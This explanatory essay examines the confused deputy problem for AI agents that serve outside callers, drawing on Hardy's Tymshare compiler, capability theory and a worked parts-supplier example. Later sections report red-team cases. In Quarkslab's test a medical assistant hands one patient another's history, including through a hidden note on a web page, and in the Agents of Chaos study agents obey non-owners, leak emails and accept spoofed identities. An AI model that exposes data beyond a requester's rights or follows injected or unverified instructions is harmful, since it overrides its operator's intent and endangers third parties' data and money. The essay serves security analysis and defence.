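# The confused deputy problem when an AI agent acts for outside callers

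## Called agents, callers, operators and credentials

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its next step and then takes that step through other software, such as looking up an order, sending an email, editing a file or paying out money. Some businesses now run agents that outsiders can reach, including AI agents working for other companies. Such an agent has its own company's access to databases and payment systems, but it takes requests from people and programs that have no such access. It may use its access for someone who has no right to the result, a failure long known in computer security as the confused deputy problem.

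The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026), an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, loosely defines an agent as a system that uses outside tools to pursue a goal on a user's behalf. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts more weight on autonomy, meaning that the system decides and acts with little human supervision. Tools let an agent reach a customer's record, and because the agent is autonomous, often nobody at the company reads a request before the agent acts on it.

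### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the form its inputs must take. Suppose a machine parts supplier runs an agent for its customers, and one of the agent's tools looks up orders by number. A customer asks what has happened to order 4417. The model outputs a structured request that names the lookup tool and gives "4417" as the input. Code run by the supplier reads this request, queries the order database and passes the result back to the model as more text. The model then either calls another tool or writes its answer.

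Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, states that the model never runs anything on its own. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange, in which the developer's code carries out the action the model suggests. Model vendors run a few tools, such as web search, on their own servers, but Anthropic reports that most tool traffic goes to tools that developers define and run.

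Ordinary code always sits between the model's request and the action, and that code can refuse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, builds its whole analysis around this step, because it is where the model's written plan takes effect on another system. How much the code checks depends on whoever wrote it. The simplest version checks that the request has the right form and then runs it. It cannot tell where the number 4417 came from. The model took that number from its input, which includes whatever the customer wrote.

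### Credentials

Access to the order database is restricted, so the code that runs the tools needs a credential, meaning a key, token or account that a system accepts as proof that the holder may act. Without one, the agent could discuss orders in general but could not look up a real one.

Developers often supply credentials in a hurry. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* describes the common shortcuts. Some people give an agent their own password, and afterwards nobody can tell whether the person or the agent took an action. Some developers give the agent a long-lived API key, a string of characters that a service accepts from any program that presents it. Such a key usually gives access to the whole service, and anyone who steals it can use it. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system that runs it, with short-lived tokens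 that grant only limited access.

The parts supplier has followed some of this advice. Its agent uses a service account, an account that belongs to a program instead of a person, so the supplier can at least see in its logs what the agent did. But there is only one such account, and it has broad permissions. Any of the supplier's 200 business customers may get in touch, so the account can read every customer's orders. The agent also prepares quotes, so the account can read the supplier's confidential cost prices, and it can issue refunds of up to $5,000.

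These permissions aren't obviously careless, since the agent needs each one for some part of its job. Security engineers have a rule called least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its work requires, but the rule is awkward to apply when the work depends on what people ask. Booth and colleagues ask, as an open question, how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions it will need.

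The model never sees the supplier's key or password. The supplier's code holds the credential, and the model receives each tool's description and results. This protects the credential from being stolen through the model, but it doesn't limit what the model can use the credential to do.

A system normally makes two separate checks before it lets the holder of a credential act. Authentication establishes who someone is, which the NIST glossary describes as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. Authorization decides what they may do. NIST gives several definitions of *authorization*, and the most useful one here is the process of verifying that a requested action is approved for a specific entity. A customer who passes the identity check may still have no right to read another customer's orders. Surapani and colleagues make the same point about agents, which may hold a valid token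 yet lack the authority for a particular request.

### Who may instruct the agent

The operator is the business that deploys an agent and gives it instructions and credentials. In the example, this is the supplier. A user is a person for whom the agent carries out a task. Within a single company, the aims of the operator and the user are closely aligned. When an employee asks the company's agent to find a document, for example, the company wants the agent to help.

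Both are principals, which here means parties whose instructions the agent is meant to follow. Access-control theory uses the word more widely, as do Surapani and colleagues. Their "principal hierarchy" runs from the human user through the operator, the main agent and any sub-agents to databases and services, because the identity or accountability of each one affects whether an action is legitimate. The narrow sense separates those who may direct the agent from everyone else, who are non-principals. Non-principals include whoever wrote a web page that the agent reads and a stranger whose email is in an inbox that the agent is sorting.

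A principal does not automatically get what it asks for. Surapani and colleagues note that a user may request something the operator prohibits, and that an operator may run tools a given user has no right to use.

The called agent receives a request and acts on it with its operator's credentials. The caller is the outside agent or person that sends the request. A caller's status as a principal is much less clear than the employee's. A customer's purchasing agent follows the instructions of the customer, who wants low prices and easy refunds, which the supplier does not always want to give. But the supplier deployed its own agent to serve customers, and that agent would be useless if it ignored all their requests.

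Language models have difficulty telling principals from non-principals because the operator's instructions, the user's question and the contents of a retrieved document all reach the model as text. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in the model's input so that the model takes it for an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum traces the attack to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. It distinguishes direct injection, where someone types the malicious text into the system, from indirect injection, where the text is placed in a web page, a document or a tool's output. Its example is an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions that make the recipient's email agent collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker.

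In the supplier's case, somebody could put such text in an order's comments field and wait for the agent to look up the order. But a caller can also send a polite, ordinary message, with no hidden text, asking for something it should not have, and the agent may comply.

### MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data sources, so developers do not have to write a new connection for every pairing. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. It uses an older standard, OAuth, for the tokens that give an agent access to a service. MCP has spread fast, and at its July release the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, a growing share of which take actions.

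The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to each other. An agent publishes a "card" that describes what it does, where to reach it and how to authenticate. Another agent reads the card and sends the first agent a task. More than 150 organizations back the standard, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), and companies already use it in supply chains. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending it to shopping, where a buyer's agent and a merchant's agent communicate about products, prices and delivery.

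A2A deliberately treats the called agent as opaque, according to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026). The caller gets a card, a task number and the states that the task passes through. It never learns which tools the called agent has, and the protocol does not cover what the agent does with them. In Ghumare's sample code, the roles also overlap, since the calling program's message has the role "user", the same word that a developer would use for a person at a keyboard.

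A request from one company's agent to another's therefore tends to cross two links. A protocol such as A2A carries the request from the caller to the called agent, and MCP or the operator's own code carries the resulting tool calls to the database. Both links can have sound authentication, but on the database link the called agent proves its own identity, and the caller may not be identified at all.

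### Four requests to a parts supplier

One of the supplier's 200 customers uses a purchasing agent it bought from another vendor. The supplier cannot inspect this agent and does not know its instructions. This case is at the edge of current official guidance. Booth and colleagues plan to start their project with agents inside an enterprise, where the enterprise has more control, and to leave external agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase.

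The purchasing agent is the caller, and the supplier's agent is the called agent. The caller sends four requests:

- (a) the status of its own order;
- (b) the status of another customer's order;
- (c) a quote that the supplier's agent can only work out from the confidential cost prices;
- (d) a $4,000 refund on its own order, to a bank account that the supplier does not have on file.

The service account permits all four. If the supplier's agent turns them into the matching tool calls, no system behind it will reject the calls.

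Requests (a) and (b) use the same tool in the same way and differ only in the order number. The database checks whether the service account may read the order, and both requests pass because the account must be able to read every customer's orders. The check does not include which customer is asking, which is the fact that would distinguish the two requests.

The problem in (c) is different. The customer makes an ordinary request for a quote and does not ask to see a cost price. To answer, however, the agent has to read data that the customer may not read, and the answer can reveal some of it. If the customer knows that the supplier always adds 25% to its cost, a quote of $125 reveals a cost of $100.

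Request (d) passes the checks the supplier set up, since the order belongs to the customer and $4,000 is under the $5,000 limit. Only the destination is odd. The customer may have changed banks, or someone may have taken control of its purchasing agent, perhaps by prompt injection, to get the money. The supplier's agent would receive the same message in either case, and authentication would not help much, because the message does come from the customer's agent.

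Which of the four should the supplier's agent carry out, and what should stop the rest?

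## What a confused deputy is

The problem in request (b), in which one customer asks for another's order, is much older than AI agents. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls it a "nearly true story" because he changed some inessential details.

### The compiler and the billing file

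Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was stored in a system directory, SYSX. Customers could also name a file where the compiler would write optional debugging output.

Tymshare's staff wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they changed the compiler to record this in a statistics file, (SYSX)STAT, whose name they built into the compiler. Ordinary customers had no right to write in SYSX, so a compiler that ran only with a customer's rights could not have updated the file. The staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write any file in its own directory, SYSX.

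SYSX also contained the billing information, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. One user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging file. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for output. The operating system found the license and opened the file. The compiler then wrote debugging text over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Each part worked as designed. The user filled in an option that the compiler offered, the compiler wrote its output to the file the user named, and the operating system applied its license rule correctly. The license also had a good purpose. Hardy says the code for the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when somebody added the license. To notice this, the staff would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

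Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler "serves two masters", running with authority from each. A customer who ran it lent it the customer's own authority, which it needed to write debugging output. The license gave it authority over SYSX, which it needed to write statistics. But the compiler had no way to specify which authority it meant to use. Its request to the operating system contained a file name, and the license was enough to get the file opened, whoever had chosen the name.

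Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, reduces the story to four conditions:

1. The user has no right to perform some operation on some resource.
2. The deputy has that right.
3. The user sends the deputy a request.
4. As a consequence of the request, the deputy performs the operation.

Taken literally, these conditions are too broad. They cover every normal run of the compiler, which writes to the statistics file even though the customer running it may not. Gallo allows for this by including in a user's rights the operations that the user may cause, as well as those the user may perform directly. A customer may cause the compiler to add an entry to the statistics but may not cause it to replace the file with debugging text. So a program is a confused deputy when, because of someone's request, it uses its own authority to do something that the requester has no right to do or to cause.

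### The repairs Hardy rejected

Hardy considers having the compiler check the file name, but finds a fault in each possible check. The compiler can't refuse every file outside the customer's directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't refuse names in SYSX, because that directory name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. A check for (SYSX)BILL alone would miss the other sensitive files in the directory, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

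Changing the operating system's rules was no easier. Each new clause that let programs open more files created security holes in programs that had been safe, and each new restriction broke programs that had worked. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Tymshare tried a more principled repair, a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could select the customer's authority before writing debugging output, and an attempt to open (SYSX)BILL would then fail. This handles the case in the story, but Hardy complains that the mechanism did not stay simple. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, there were other kinds of authority besides access to files, and the changes spread through the system. The repair also depends on programmers remembering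 to select the right authority before every write.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities. A capability is a token that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it, and a program cannot forge one. The staff would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it one for the file that should receive the debugging output. The compiler would use the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A customer with no right to write to (SYSX)BILL would have no capability for that file, so they could not direct the debugging output there.

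Unix-like operating systems, such as Linux and macOS, have something close to this. When a program opens a file, it receives a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file and the program's permission to read or write it. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* use descriptors to fix the compiler. A small launcher program with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes only its descriptor to the compiler. If the launcher cannot open the billing file, the compiler never receives a descriptor for it.

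The license is an example of ambient authority, a term that *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a building without keys, where a door opens if the person walking up to it is allowed through. Opening a file by name on Unix works the same way. The program gives a name, and the request succeeds or fails depending on which account the program runs under. Because the program doesn't present a particular permission, it can't tie one to a purpose.

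Most systems store an access control list with each resource, recording who may do what to it. A long-standing view is that these lists are equivalent to capabilities. Both can be described by a table with a row for each program or user, a column for each file, and the permitted actions in each cell. An access list stores a column and a set of capabilities stores a row, so both seem to contain the same information.

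Miller and colleagues call this the Equivalence Myth. The table shows rights at a single moment, and it leaves out how programs refer to files and how rights change over time. An access list points from the file to its users, so a program needs a separate way to say which file it means, normally a name, which gives no rights. A capability points from the program to the file, so it both identifies the file and gives the program rights to it. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority", where designating a resource means picking it out, and they argue that no access-list system can have it.

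Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), later formally proved that access control and capabilities differ. They defined a small programming language and two sets of rules for running it. The access-control rules check a program's rights when it writes to a memory location. The capability rules stop a program from ever obtaining a write capability that it may not use. A program that only copies a reference to a location it has no right to change therefore runs to the end under the access-control rules but halts under the capability rules. The access-control rules allow everything that the capability rules allow, and more.

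### Failures that resemble it

A confused deputy misuses its own credential, so a defence against stolen credentials may not stop it. Some modern tokens, for example, work only together with a secret key that the rightful holder keeps, which makes a copied token useless. Gallo points out that this binding controls who may present a token, but not whether the holder is using it for the right request. At Tymshare the license never left the compiler, so binding it more tightly to the compiler would not have prevented the misuse.

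Hardy calls the Trojan horse the "companion problem". A Trojan horse is a program with a hidden purpose that abuses the authority of the person who runs it. Tymshare's compiler had no hidden purpose, and the harm came from its user's request.

Specialists don't always agree on what counts as a confused deputy. In the mailing-list thread *Is this a confused deputy?* (Karp, 2025), the capability researcher Alan Karp imagines that Alice keeps a file for each letter of the alphabet and asks Bob's service which files to update for a given word. Bob names a file that has nothing to do with the word, and Alice overwrites it with her own permissions. One participant called Bob a "malicious trustee", and another objected that Alice had asked for the answer and could check it. A third first thought it was a type error, a mistake about what kind of data Alice should accept, but later concluded that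 Alice was Bob's deputy after all. Karp thought it didn't matter who asked whom, since in both stories one party names a file and the other writes to it. He seems right about the mechanism, because Bob's answer has the same role as the customer's file name.

The license covered a whole directory, though the compiler needed only one file. A narrower license would have saved the billing data, but a customer could still have named (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file and destroyed the statistics. Hardy notes that any repair must protect this file too. In later retellings by Miller and colleagues and by Rajani and colleagues, the compiler's job includes writing the billing file, so it has no excess permission, and the attack still works. Least privilege therefore reduces the damage a confused deputy can do, but a deputy with only the permissions it needs can still misuse them.

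Prompt injection is one way to confuse a deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example without injection, in which an authenticated user asks an agent to show all employee salaries. The user does not have permission to read the personnel database, but the agent does, and it answers.

Injection can also happen without a confused deputy. Hidden text on a web page might make a chatbot recommend a particular brand of shoes, which takes no special access. The two overlap when injected text leads an agent to use access that the writer of the text lacks. A blog post from the security company Semgrep, *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), calls this overlap a "classic confused deputy". That fits Gallo's four conditions if the injected text counts as a request. The *Framework* would classify it differently, since its definition requires an authenticated user and the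 author of a web page is not one. Either way, a filter that finds hidden instructions would let the salary question through.

### Do capabilities cure the problem?

According to the Semgrep post, a capability system has "No confused deputies". Miller and colleagues make a more careful argument in two steps. The first step is to remove ambient authority. A program with ambient authority cannot identify which authority it is using, so it cannot limit each authority to its purpose. Removing ambient authority makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a program might still try every authority it holds on every resource. The second step is to make naming a resource inseparable from having authority over it. In Hardy's story, one party supplied the authority and another supplied the name, and the compiler combined them. If nobody can name a resource without having the right to use it,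 a malicious party can't direct the deputy to a resource that party may not use. Miller and colleagues conclude that this common type of confused deputy problem then cannot occur, though they add that no security model prevents people from writing bad programs.

An obvious alternative is to check who is asking and let the deputy do only what that person could do. Spiessens's doctoral thesis, *Patterns of Safe Collaboration* (2007), raises two difficulties with this. First, if one person delegates a task to a second, who passes it on to the deputy, it's unclear whose rights should count. Second, knowing who the caller is doesn't show what the deputy intends to use its own authority for. For example, the compiler must write to the statistics file on every run, although no customer may write to it.

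The deputy could go further and log in as the caller. Karp considers this in *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability* (2019). In his test, Alice calls Bob's service and tells it to use Carol's service. If Bob cannot call Carol with Alice's permissions, there is a vulnerability. Karp expects people to answer that Bob should authenticate as Alice, but objects that this gives Bob far more authority than the task needs. A dishonest Bob could then do anything Alice can, which recreates the conditions for a Trojan horse. Bob may also need to give Carol something that he is allowed to use and Alice is not, as the compiler did with its statistics file.

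Capabilities avoid these difficulties because the caller hands over only what the task requires. Spiessens notes that the deputy must still use the caller's capabilities for the caller's work and its own capabilities only for its own records. He adds that confusion is then avoidable, but not trivial to avoid. To look for the restrictions a deputy must observe, he used a model checker, a program that searches through a design's possible behaviours.

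A programmer can easily lose the protection. Karp asked in his thread *Confused deputy* (2026) whether anyone had proved confused deputies impossible in a capability system. William Leslie replied that a deputy can put its capabilities in a table and let the client choose one. The client then chooses by name again, and the deputy supplies the authority. An AI agent that can open every order and takes the order number from the caller works the same way. Mark Miller, the first author of the 2003 paper, wrote in the same thread that its argument applies to a deputy that uses only capabilities to designate resources. He called this a severe restriction that many normal deputies do not meet, although he thinks most of them are safe anyway. His rule of thumb is that a deputy is probably safe if it avoids rights amplification, in which two capabilities together open something that neither opens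 alone.

Rajani and colleagues went looking for attacks that survive even under strict capability rules. They first needed a definition, and theirs compares what happened with what the attacker could have done alone. Take all the memory locations that an attacker would like to change. A program is free from confused deputy attacks if, whatever code the attacker runs, at least one of these holds for each location:

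- The attacker has no control over the result: with any other attacking code, the location would have ended up with the same value.
- The attacker had no need of a deputy: some code running with only the attacker's authority could have put that value there.

An attack is therefore a case where the attacker influences a value it could not have written directly. In their version of the compiler story, the attacker names the billing file as the place for the compiled program. This is an attack because the attacker has no right to write to the billing file but can control its contents by changing the source program. The capability rules prevent it because the attacker can never obtain a write capability for the billing file to pass to the compiler.

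Suppose a trusted program reads a number from a location that anyone may change and writes it to a protected one. If an attacker writes 42 in the first location, the program writes 42 in the second. The attacker supplied only a value, and the program already had the only capability it needed. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which a website visitor types database commands into a form and the web server passes them to a database that the visitor can't reach. In another of their examples, the attacker sets a yes-or-no value that decides which of two numbers a trusted program writes. In a third, a powerful capability is already in memory when the attack begins, and the trusted program picks it up and uses it to write a value the attacker chose. They describe all of these as implicit designation, in contrast to explicit designation, where the attacker hands over the reference.

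They then prove that capabilities prevent every attack under a strong condition. Neither the initial memory nor the code of trusted programs may contain a write capability for a location that the attacker wants to change and cannot write to directly. The rules preserve this condition as the program runs, so nobody ever writes to those locations and the attacker gains nothing. By their own account, the restriction makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Even Hardy's repaired compiler, with its capability for the statistics file, violates the condition unless the programmer marks the code that writes statistics as "endorsed". Endorsement permits intended influence. For instance, the compiler should write a customer's bill, and the customer's source code should affect it. The definition exempts endorsed code, so the guarantee depends on the programmer's judgment about what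 to endorse.

Their alternative tracks where values come from. Each value carries a label for the least trusted source that influenced it, and the system refuses to write a value with a low label to a protected location. If the labels also follow influence through "if" statements and loops, this stops every confused deputy attack in their language without any condition on unendorsed code or the initial memory. But it also stops harmless programs, such as a trusted program that reads a less trusted location before choosing what to write, even when no attacker is present.

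Whether the copied 42 is a confused deputy attack depends on the definition. In Karp's 2026 thread, a confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource somebody else designated. The copying example doesn't fit that definition, because only the programmer chose the location. Gallo (2026), in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, distinguishes a request that leads to an action the requester lacks authority for from an untrusted party's influence on a protected value. If the requester has authority for the action, an authority check will allow it, but a rule about influence may still refuse it. *Type-Confusion Security* (2026) proves that programs that pass its type checker are free of confused deputy attacks, but it uses the term to mean that an attacker reaches a trusted function from a less trusted context than the function accepts. These differences in definition make proofs in this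 field hard to compare.

The 2003 argument still holds for the case Hardy described, where the caller picks the resource and the deputy uses only the caller's capability to reach it. In *Proof-of-Continuity*, Gallo agrees that capabilities prevent confusion in this single-step case, but adds that the protection lapses if a program keeps a capability and later uses it for an unrelated request. Capabilities also do not validate the values a caller supplies. If a caller requests a refund it is due but gives a stranger's bank account, the deputy cannot tell from a capability for that order that anything is wrong.

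## How a called AI agent becomes a confused deputy

### A formal condition

The salary example in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* illustrates a formal condition. The framework treats everything that can supply information to an agent as a "source", including people, files, databases, tools and the agent itself. An agent is a confused deputy when its action reaches a resource, s_target, and three things hold:

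- s_user ∈ S_auth,t
- (s_user, s_target) ∉ R
- (s_agent, s_target) ∈ R

The symbol ∈ means "belongs to" and ∉ means "does not belong to". The person who began the task is s_user, and the agent is s_agent. S_auth,t is the set of sources that count as authenticated at step t of the agent's work. This set can change between steps, for example when a user logs out. R is the set of permissions. A pair (x, y) in R means that x may access or influence y. For example, R may contain (user A, user A's calendar) but not (user A, user B's calendar).

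A called agent becomes a confused deputy when it uses its own permission to access a resource for an authenticated user who lacks that permission. In the salary example, the resource is the personnel database.

For the parts supplier, s_user is the customer's purchasing agent and s_agent is the supplier's agent. Applying the condition here goes beyond the framework's scope, which covers one agent working for one authenticated user and leaves delegation between agents to later work. Request (b), for another customer's order, still fits the condition exactly, because the customer has logged in and has no permission for that order, but the supplier's agent reads it on the customer's behalf anyway.

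Whether request (a), for the customer's own order, meets the condition depends on what counts as one resource. If R has an entry for each order, the customer has permission for order 4417 and the request doesn't meet the condition. If the supplier's whole order database is one resource, as the personnel database is in the salary example, no customer has permission for it, so telling a customer about its own order meets the condition. The condition gives sensible answers here only if somebody has written down permissions for individual records.

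Request (d), the $4,000 refund to an unfamiliar bank account, meets the condition because the customer has no right to move the supplier's money but the agent does. Every other refund the agent pays also meets it, including refunds that nobody would question.

The same problem arises with request (c), the quote. The customer may not read the cost prices, but the agent may, and it reads them because the customer asked for a quote. The supplier gave the agent the cost prices so that it could prepare quotes for people who are not allowed to see them. Similarly, a pharmacist makes no mistake by fetching a prescription from a cabinet that customers may not open. Businesses employ deputies to use authority that the people they serve don't have, so a condition that rules this out would rule out most of a deputy's ordinary work.

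*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) uses a different definition but has a similar problem. Its definition depends on whether the program that acts has authority for the action from a source other than the request. The supplier's agent does, because its service account gives it access to cost prices, but this is also true when it prepares an ordinary quote.

### The access test and the purpose test

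The formal condition amounts to an access test, which an action fails if the caller could not have done it itself. The alternative is a purpose test, which an action fails if the operator did not give the agent its authority for that use.

Hardy's compiler shows how the access test and the purpose test differ. On a normal run it records language use in the statistics file, but if a customer names that file as the place for output, it destroys the statistics. *Capabilities and other protection mechanisms*, a set of MIT lecture notes, points out that a user could not have written to the file without the compiler. The customer, the file and the permission are the same in both cases, so the access test gives the same answer. The purpose test gives different answers, because Tymshare's staff granted the permission for recording statistics and not for saving customers' output.

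| Action | Access test | Purpose test |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Status of the caller's own order | Passes only if customers have rights to individual orders | Passes |
| (b) Status of another customer's order | Fails | Fails |
| (c) Quote based on confidential costs | Fails | Reading the costs passes, but revealing them fails |
| (d) Refund to an unfamiliar account | Fails, like every refund | Depends on whose account it is |
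| Compiler records statistics | Fails | Passes |
| Compiler writes a customer's output over the billing file | Fails | Fails |
| Compiler writes a customer's output over the statistics file | Fails | Fails |

The purpose test fits Hardy's case better and is close to his own description, which blamed the loss on "unintended application of the compiler's authority". The access test could be repaired by saying that customers have a right to cause the compiler to record statistics, even though they may not write the file themselves. But deciding what customers may cause requires asking what the staff granted the license for, so the repaired test is largely the same as the purpose test.

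One problem with the purpose test is that systems rarely record purposes. Surapani and colleagues note that a typical OAuth permission, such as one to read files, does not state the task, the relevant documents or who may receive the contents. Likewise, the supplier's staff know that its service account can read orders so that customers can be told about their own, but the database records only the permission.

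When an agent acts for an outside caller, its actions also have to be checked against the purpose the operator had in mind when it granted the authority. The *Framework* has a separate category, "capability misuse", for an agent that uses a tool it is allowed to use in a way that does not serve the task. ("Capability" here means something the agent is able to do, not Hardy's kind of token.) The *Framework* gives the example of a cooking assistant that looks up a user's medical records when the user only wanted recipe ideas. The check for this misuse compares the action with the objective in the user's request, so it would approve reading the other customer's order in (b), because that serves the caller's objective.

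For request (c), the purpose test has to cover what the agent tells the customer as well as what it reads. The supplier wants customers to know its prices but not its costs, and with a fixed 25% markup each price reveals a cost. Even with a less regular markup, a customer might work out the costs from hundreds of quotes. Surapani and colleagues compare this kind of inference to "tracker" attacks on statistical databases, in which several harmless queries together reveal a protected figure. They add that limiting each tool separately does not prevent it. If the markup never varies, no instruction to the agent would help either, and the supplier would have to change how it sets prices.

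The purpose test can't settle (d) until we know whether the new account belongs to the customer or to a thief. The supplier lets its agent pay refunds so that customers get their own money back, and the payment serves that purpose only if the account is the customer's.

The purpose test alone is too broad because it also covers a different fault, in which an agent misuses its authority without anybody asking it to, as in the cooking assistant example. Combining the tests gives a workable definition. An agent is a confused deputy when a request leads it to use its authority for a purpose its operator did not grant it for, and this gives someone a result they had no right to obtain themselves.

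### Three ways in

A caller may get someone else's data just by asking for it. The security firm Quarkslab demonstrated this with a fictional medical assistant built on a 2024 Claude model. The assistant had a tool that took a patient's number and returned that patient's history. The tester logged in as one patient and asked for the history of another by number, and the assistant supplied it. The supplier's order lookup has the same design.

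Agents that work for real people also carry out plain requests from outsiders. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers tried to break AI agents that had their own email and chat accounts and could run commands on a server. When people other than an agent's owner asked it to list files, transfer data or run commands, it usually complied. One researcher complained of a lost email, accused the agent of a privacy breach, said time was short and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent returned 124 records, mostly unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine messages. The agents had few technical limits, so the study tested what the models would do with little else to stop them.

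Another non-owner, a researcher, asked an agent to find a way to put an image on the web. The request largely passes the access test, since the researcher could presumably have uploaded the image without help. But the owner paid for the computing, so Shapira and colleagues count such requests as exploitation. This is more a misuse of the owner's resources than a confused deputy problem in Hardy's sense.

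A caller can also pass on text that someone else wrote. Quarkslab added an instruction restricting its assistant to the logged-in patient's records, and the direct request stopped working. The tester then gave the assistant a web page about a diabetes study, with a hidden note that presented another patient's history as necessary for the analysis. The assistant retrieved the history. The tester wrote this page, but a caller might pass on such text without noticing the hidden note. For example, the customer's purchasing agent could copy a product description containing a hidden note from a third company's website into its message to the supplier.

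Surapani and colleagues work through a longer example:

1. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox.
2. The agent reads a message that contains text from an untrusted source.
3. The text asks for something else, such as forwarding data or starting a payment.
4. The agent passes this on to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was only to read.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and carries out the instruction.
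6. The payment service can tell whose credential it is, but not that text in an email prompted the payment.

The "read only" limit was lost at step 4 because it was in the user's request but not in the credential. The finance agent therefore could not detect that the payment went beyond the task, and the payment service had even less information.

In the remaining route, the agent mistakes the caller for someone else. Shapira and colleagues list identity spoofing among the weaknesses they found, and warn that an identity shown in a chat is not a verified authority. Sometimes a caller doesn't need to impersonate anyone. A researcher introduced himself to one of their agents, mentioned its owner by name, said his whole team would be emailing the agent, and claimed to have an urgent deadline. The agent gave him a list of the owner's recent emails.

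The supplier could mistake a caller's identity in two ways. A thief might log in with a customer's stolen password, and the login system would accept the thief as the customer, as an ordinary website would. Or a genuine customer might log in and write that it is the supplier's accounts department. The login system has identified this caller correctly, but the model may disregard that identification because of the claim in the message. A conventional order system could not make this second mistake because it does not read messages.

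Agents can be equally trusting of the agents they call. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) reports that the software that chooses among agents accepts their published descriptions without verifying them, and cites work in which forged A2A cards still change which agent is chosen. An agent that accepts a forged card may send a task and any accompanying data to an impostor.

### Who starts the session and who writes the instruction

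Suppose the user in the invoice example works in accounts and is allowed to make payments. Under the formal condition, the agent is then not a confused deputy, because s_user has permission for the target. But the agent has still sent money where the email's author wanted it to go, and that person had no right to make the payment and never logged in to anything.

The session starter is the party that opens the exchange with the agent and whose login, if there is one, the system checks. The instruction author is the party that wrote the words the agent acted on. A caller that asks directly has both roles, but a caller that passes on someone else's text is only the session starter. If we replace s_user with the instruction author, the condition on permissions correctly identifies the invoice case, but we have to drop its requirement that the user be authenticated.

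Surapani and colleagues make a similar division with two graphs. The delegation graph shows who holds authority and who gave it to whom, and it includes the session starter. The provenance graph shows where each piece of content came from and where it can go, and it includes the instruction author. An inbox appears in both, because the agent needs permission to read it and its messages can contain instructions. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should consult both graphs whenever an agent calls a tool.

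Much research on prompt injection assumes that trusted and untrusted roles are separate. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) assumes a trusted user who sets the task, untrusted outsiders who provide content, and an agent that is "honest but vulnerable". This threat model suits an employee's assistant, but an outside caller fits neither the trusted nor the untrusted role. Request (b) shows why the supplier can't treat the purchasing agent as a trusted user. But if the supplier ignored the purchasing agent's instructions, as it would ignore instructions on a web page, it couldn't answer request (a).

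The *Framework* uses two idealized functions to trace an action to its sources. One identifies which parts of the agent's input led to the action, and the other identifies the source of each part. An indirect prompt injection occurs when one of those sources is unauthenticated and the action does not serve the user's task. By this rule, a cooking agent can follow a recipe website's instruction to bake at 350°F but not an instruction to send out the user's data.

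The rule is less clear when a malicious instruction changes a detail of a legitimate task. In one of the framework's examples, a user asks for dinner ingredients, and text in a recipe tells the agent which payment method to use. The discussion of this example classifies it as a violation. But under the framework's formula, an instruction from an unauthenticated source is allowed whenever the resulting action serves the user's task, and this purchase does. Request (d) has the same structure, because the customer may want the refund even though the bank account number came from somebody else. In the taxonomy of Rajani and colleagues, as Gallo summarizes it, this would be a value attack, like the one in which a trusted program copies the attacker's 42.

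Finding the instruction author is difficult in practice. The *Framework* describes tracing a model's action back to the responsible inputs as an open problem in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. It also acknowledges that its definition treats text as either an instruction or not, although text can influence a model to any degree. *Beyond Proof of Possession* proves that confused deputies, as it defines them, cannot occur if the system checks every action and correctly attributes each one to the request that caused it. For an agent built on a language model, correct attribution would require solving much of the open problem that the *Framework* describes.

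The link between a request and its effects can also be lost in ordinary software. *Beyond Proof of Possession* considers systems in which programs hold no authority of their own and every chain of authority starts at an independent gate. Even there, a request can cause the gate to start a new chain, and the actions that follow then seem unrelated to the request. For example, a caller's complaint might lead the supplier's agent to open an internal ticket, which a second agent later resolves with a refund. The refund would appear to come from the supplier's own staff process.

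The operator can trace an outside caller's request only a short way back toward its author. The purchasing agent's message about the refund could reflect the customer's wishes, instructions from the agent's vendor, or text on a website the agent visited.

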